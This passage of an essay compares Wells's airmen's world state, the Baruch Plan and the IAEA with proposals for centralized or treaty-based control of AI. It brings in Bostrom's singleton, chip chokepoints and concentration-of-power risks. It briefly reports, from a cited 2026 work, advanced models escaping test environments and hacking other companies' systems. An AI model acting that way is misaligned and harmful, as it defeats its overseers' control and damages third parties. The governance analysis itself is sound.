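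Zaidi (2021) argues in *Wings for Peace*, a chapter of his book, that the British proposals were also designed to protect British aviation and slow the spread of American airlines. Most American internationalists agreed with their government and industry that flying should be as free of regulation as possible, which suited the United States because it was best placed to dominate aviation. The American Historical Association wrote that almost every country planned routes over its neighbors but wanted to restrict flights over its own territory. The Soviet Union did not attend the conference.

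The delegates at Chicago confirmed each state's sovereignty over its airspace. They agreed to create the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for safety and navigation. It owns no airliners and has no right to requisition any. Governments accepted it because pilots crossing borders need shared rules, and because those rules left the airlines under national control.

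### The Baruch Plan

After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, internationalists turned their attention from aviation to atomic energy. In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an official American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under it, an international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that could produce material for bombs. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would dispose of its own bombs once the controls were working.

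The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto and wanted atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first, which meant the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what other countries were building. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection and stopped its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Zaidi (2021), in the short summary *Technological Internationalism*, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to the growing nuclear arms race and the Cold War.

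David Lilienthal, who had helped shape the American policy, later thought the approach itself had been wrong. In lectures at Princeton in 1963, he said that he and his colleagues had been so impressed by the bomb's power that they looked for an equally sweeping "Grand Solution". In his view, they had treated atomic energy as one problem with one answer and lost sight of the ordinary military and political disputes around it. Zaidi thinks Lilienthal made the plans sound more uniform than they were, since their supporters had different political aims and national interests.

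Governments did later accept a narrower form of atomic control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants and accounts for their material to check that governments are not diverting it to weapons. The plants remain in national or private hands. The agency has no force of its own, so it has to report violations to its member states and the Security Council.

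## What Wells's scheme can show about centralized control of AI

Advanced AI has revived the argument that a single authority should control a dangerous technology, but few people on either side cite Wells. Those who do mostly cite *The World Set Free*, his 1914 novel about atomic bombs, rather than the airmen in his 1933 book.

### Two readings of one novel

In the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Scott Alexander praised Wells for foreseeing nuclear weapons but dismissed his forecast that they would lead to world government: "Sorry, Wells. It was a nice thought." He then told a parable. In 1920, a group of rich and educated people fear that America will get the atomic bomb first and rule the world, so they start their own Manhattan Project. They learn that a bomb needs uranium, which one country could monopolize, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts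 of a Model T engine. A mistake in building it will usually destroy half the planet. They send instructions to every household in the world, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

Alexander was criticizing OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had just founded with a promise to spread AI widely so that nobody could monopolize it. He agreed that this would help if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. But he argued that if it improved suddenly and was hard to control, publishing the designs would let the most careless developer determine how fast AI was developed. He also doubted that anyone could "use" a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He wrote that everyone should "cry tears of joy and declare victory" if a villain managed to control the first one.

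The parable supports keeping dangerous designs secret, but not a world government. Alexander himself noted that the United States was once the only country with atomic bombs and mostly failed to exploit its advantage.

Kenan Malik's *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the novel. Malik objects to Wells's King Egbert, who expects the governed to "show their consent by silence". He uses the term "Egbert manoeuvre" for the claim that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, beyond the reach of democratic pressure. His main example is also OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk in an email that as AI developed it would be "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

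Malik thought AI's problems were social and not existential, partly because the models of 2024 had "negligible understanding of the real world". That premise is less plausible now. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn 2026) describes advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. Malik's objection still holds, though, because who controls a technology matters more when the technology is dangerous.

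Alexander had already considered the danger that worries Malik. He preferred constitutional government to rule by the head of Google, but he thought even the latter would be trivial compared with human extinction. He also expected governments to break up any company that grew too strong. He and Malik disagree mainly about which disaster is more likely.

Explicit uses of Wells's world state remained rare in 2025 and 2026. Wright's *H. G. Wells's World Brain and the Plight of the Invisible Worker* relates AI to the "World Brain", Wells's plan for a world encyclopedia, rather than to his world state. Chesterman mentions *The Shape of Things to Come* only as a work that popularized the internationalization of aviation. He also notes that Zaidi's history mentions AI just once, on its last page, where Zaidi writes that AI, like aviation and atomic energy, offers economic growth, arms races "and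 possibly the extinction of the human race".

Other writers find precedents elsewhere. Ferguson (2026) reports in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* that Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that his ideas about life with AI came from Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels. In those novels, superintelligent "Minds" rule people who never have to work. Hedges (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* that the historian Jill Lepore connects Silicon Valley's leaders with the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century.

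### From scientific elites to the singleton

*Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), by Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, traces a century of thinkers who wanted science to remake human beings and world politics. Wells is not among the six people it concentrates on. In the 1920s the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued that modern weapons had turned nationalism into "a world-devouring conflagration". He and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal looked forward to a technocratic world government, and Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead the way. Bernal also imagined that the earth might eventually become a human zoo, "so intelligently managed" that its inhabitants would not know anyone was observing them.

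After the Second World War the biologist Julian Huxley, who had written *The Science of Life* with Wells and Wells's son, put his hopes in education and UNESCO instead of a world state. Libertarians of the 1980s and 1990s wanted markets to replace governments. Bostrom then returned to the idea of a single authority. Bell and Taillandier stress that he does not share the older socialists' wish to abolish capitalism and sovereign states. They show that Bostrom's ideas resemble those of the 1920s, but the resemblance is not evidence that he took anything from Wells. His paper on the singleton does not cite Wells.

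In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a single agency that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control the major features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, so it need not be a world state. CWPS (2025), a blog that presents AI as a new reason for world government, advocates the democratic kind, "free and federal".

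By Bostrom's definition, Wells's Control is not yet a singleton in 1965, because it cannot stop the old governments from reviving and defying it, but the second Council is one. The world may still have a singleton after the Council resigns. Bostrom would also count a set of values that everyone shares, if it coordinated people's actions well enough, and two generations in a single school system have given Wells's people such values.

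Bostrom argues that a singleton could stop arms races and prevent one state or group from using a decisive lead in AI to exploit everyone else. Separate governments may be unable to do this because each fears the others will go ahead. But a singleton could also govern badly. When one country is badly governed, its people can emigrate, foreign ideas can get in, and other states can overtake or invade it. People under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, and Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control might make its rule permanent.

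Bell and Taillandier report that libertarian transhumanists have attacked Bostrom's vision as the ultimate form of "AI vanguardism", a charge they trace to a 2015 work by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. A vanguard acts on behalf of people who have not chosen it, because it believes it understands their interests better than they do. The charge fits Wells's Modern State Society, which selects its own members, but it fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton less well, since a democratic republic would also count. It is most convincing when a small team creates a singleton by building a superintelligence and everyone else has to live under the values the team has given it.

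### Aerodromes and chips

The position of Wells's airmen resembles that of whoever controls the hardware for AI, though neither Alexander nor Malik discusses the airmen. Pilots needed aerodromes and fuel, just as AI developers need specialized chips and data centers. Few companies can make the best chips, and large data centers are hard to hide. The United States has already used export controls to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips, which Chesterman cites as part of the rivalry between the two countries. A group of governments could go further and make developers register, as the Control did with pilots, and cut off anyone who refused.

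But aeroplanes have to land, and every landing gave the Control another chance to refuse service. A developer needs a great many chips to train a leading model, but anyone who later gets a copy can run it on far fewer. Chesterman doubts the comparison between AI and nuclear energy for a related reason. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials found in particular places, while AI covers many techniques with very wide uses, and he expects AI weapons to be cheaper to build and easier to hide than atomic bombs. His doubt applies most strongly to models already in circulation, and less to training new frontier models, which takes equipment that an inspector could find.

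Wells's airmen could also defy Moscow because they were in Basra with their aircraft. A data center stays in one place and needs land and electricity from some country, whose government can send in the police. Existing states, rather than a society of technicians, are therefore most likely to control this chokepoint.

### Guardians and shareholders

Wells's technicians claim authority on the grounds that they understand the machines and serve the whole world. Some critics think AI companies make a similar claim. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that developers who warn of catastrophe have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that conveniently requires enormous investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. Finn, discussing Lepore's book, sees a contradiction between calling AI incredibly dangerous and insisting on building it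 as quickly as possible. A warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it, but that benefit is a good reason for someone else to check both the danger and the proposed remedy.

AI companies are much less united than Wells's airmen. The Fellows belong to one Society, which owns all their property, while AI companies compete for money and staff and answer to shareholders and governments. Chesterman offers a closer precedent, the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, Britain dissolved the company and put its territories and armies under a minister who answered to Parliament, but not to the Indians under British rule. Chesterman thinks governments could one day take over the most powerful AI companies in the same way, although he sees no appetite for it yet.

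Wells could take for granted that pilots would control their aeroplanes, but the holders of an AI system might be unable to control it. Alexander pointed out that computer programs rarely do what their makers want the first time, and that people might be unable to correct a system more powerful than they are. If so, moving the system from a company to a world directorate would not solve the problem, because the directorate could not control it either. The better argument for a single authority is that, before anyone builds such a system, it could end the race between developers and give them time to test their work.

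### Police who would never refuse

The Control needs people to fly its aircraft and drop its gas, and people sometimes disobey, as Roselli did when he gassed the Pope at Ostia against orders. An automated force that worked as intended would not have done that, but it would have carried out the same attack if the Council had ordered it.

No international authority could use force against today's great powers as easily as the Control uses it against Rome. War and bankruptcy have already disarmed the governments in Wells's story, but international police who tried to shut down a data center in a nuclear-armed country today would risk a nuclear war. An automated force used within a single country would meet less resistance. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher warns that if the United States automates its military and executive branch without also strengthening its checks and balances, Americans may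 give their leaders so much power that they "may never be free again".

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores an economic route to the same result, in which AI with human-level abilities concentrates the world economy so heavily that democratic institutions break down. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome. David Wood argues in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025) that the few people who will control such systems deserve as much attention as the danger that nobody will control them. All three writers describe what could happen, and no government or company has yet seized power in this way.

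Their warnings undermine Wells's account of how the Council loses power, in which it gives way because it depends on its staff. If obedient machines could do the staff's work, the staff could no longer put pressure on the Council by refusing to work, and the Council could stay in power. Disobedient machines would be outside the Council's control, so it would have no power over them to hand back.

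OpenAI's history shows that staff can use their leverage to keep a leader in place. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that governed the company dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the employees threatened to leave, and within days he had his job back and new directors had replaced most of the board. The old board had a formal power of removal, which Wells never gave anyone over his Council, but it could not keep Altman out.

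People who favor central control of AI and people who fear a seizure of power often worry about the same event. Bostrom wants a singleton partly to keep any small group from exploiting a lead in AI, and he thinks one created in advance might share the benefits more fairly. But a central authority would also be the best target for anyone who wanted to rule the world, so it would need effective limits before it gained control of AI systems. In Wells's novel, nobody outside the airmen's Society ever gets to set such limits.

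### Inspectors under a treaty

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General supported the idea of an AI watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such an agency would be much weaker than Wells's Control. Its inspectors would be experts, but they would get their powers from governments and answer to them, whereas Wells's experts answer to nobody. Malik's objection to rule by a select few therefore applies less to a treaty agency, although many of the governments supervising its inspectors would not be democratic.

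Chesterman argued for an international AI agency in 2021 and was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, so his later doubts carry some weight. In May 2025 he wrote that governments had no appetite for anything remotely as elaborate as the atomic agency. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, they had asked only for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's work on AI using existing resources. He also pointed out that companies produce nearly all the leading models, while the UN is an organization of states and often resists letting companies take part directly.

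The UN's advisers examined prominent international AI initiatives and found that the G7 countries had joined all of them, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. Chesterman notes that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing its benefits. This suggests a bargain like the one President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, when he offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up seeking the bomb. Governments could offer access to advanced AI in return for inspection, although a country that accepted would still depend on the few countries that make the chips and models.

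In a 2021 study of the Baruch Plan's failure and its lessons for AI, Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe found that people seriously considered proposals between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have seemed naive or extreme, because the bomb was so spectacular and the sense of crisis so strong. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), those proposals widen the range of AI governance that people can imagine, even though they failed. This lesson is modest, since it helps explain how a radical plan can be taken seriously, but the Soviet Union considered the American plan and still rejected it.

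The sense of crisis in 1946 came from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Chesterman saw no comparable evidence of harm from AI. The escapes that Finn describes have since given governments a more concrete reason to worry, though not one on the scale of a destroyed city. Chesterman fears that the global institutions that might have helped prevent the first true AI emergency may come too late to prevent even the second. Wells was more hopeful, since in his novels the ruin of the cities leads to a world government.

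A treaty agency set up before any emergency would not be a singleton, because a great power could still expel its inspectors. It could not stop a determined government from building a dangerous system, though it might warn other governments in time to respond. Anyone who took control of the agency would gain its inspectors and their reports, but not the chips, the models or an army.
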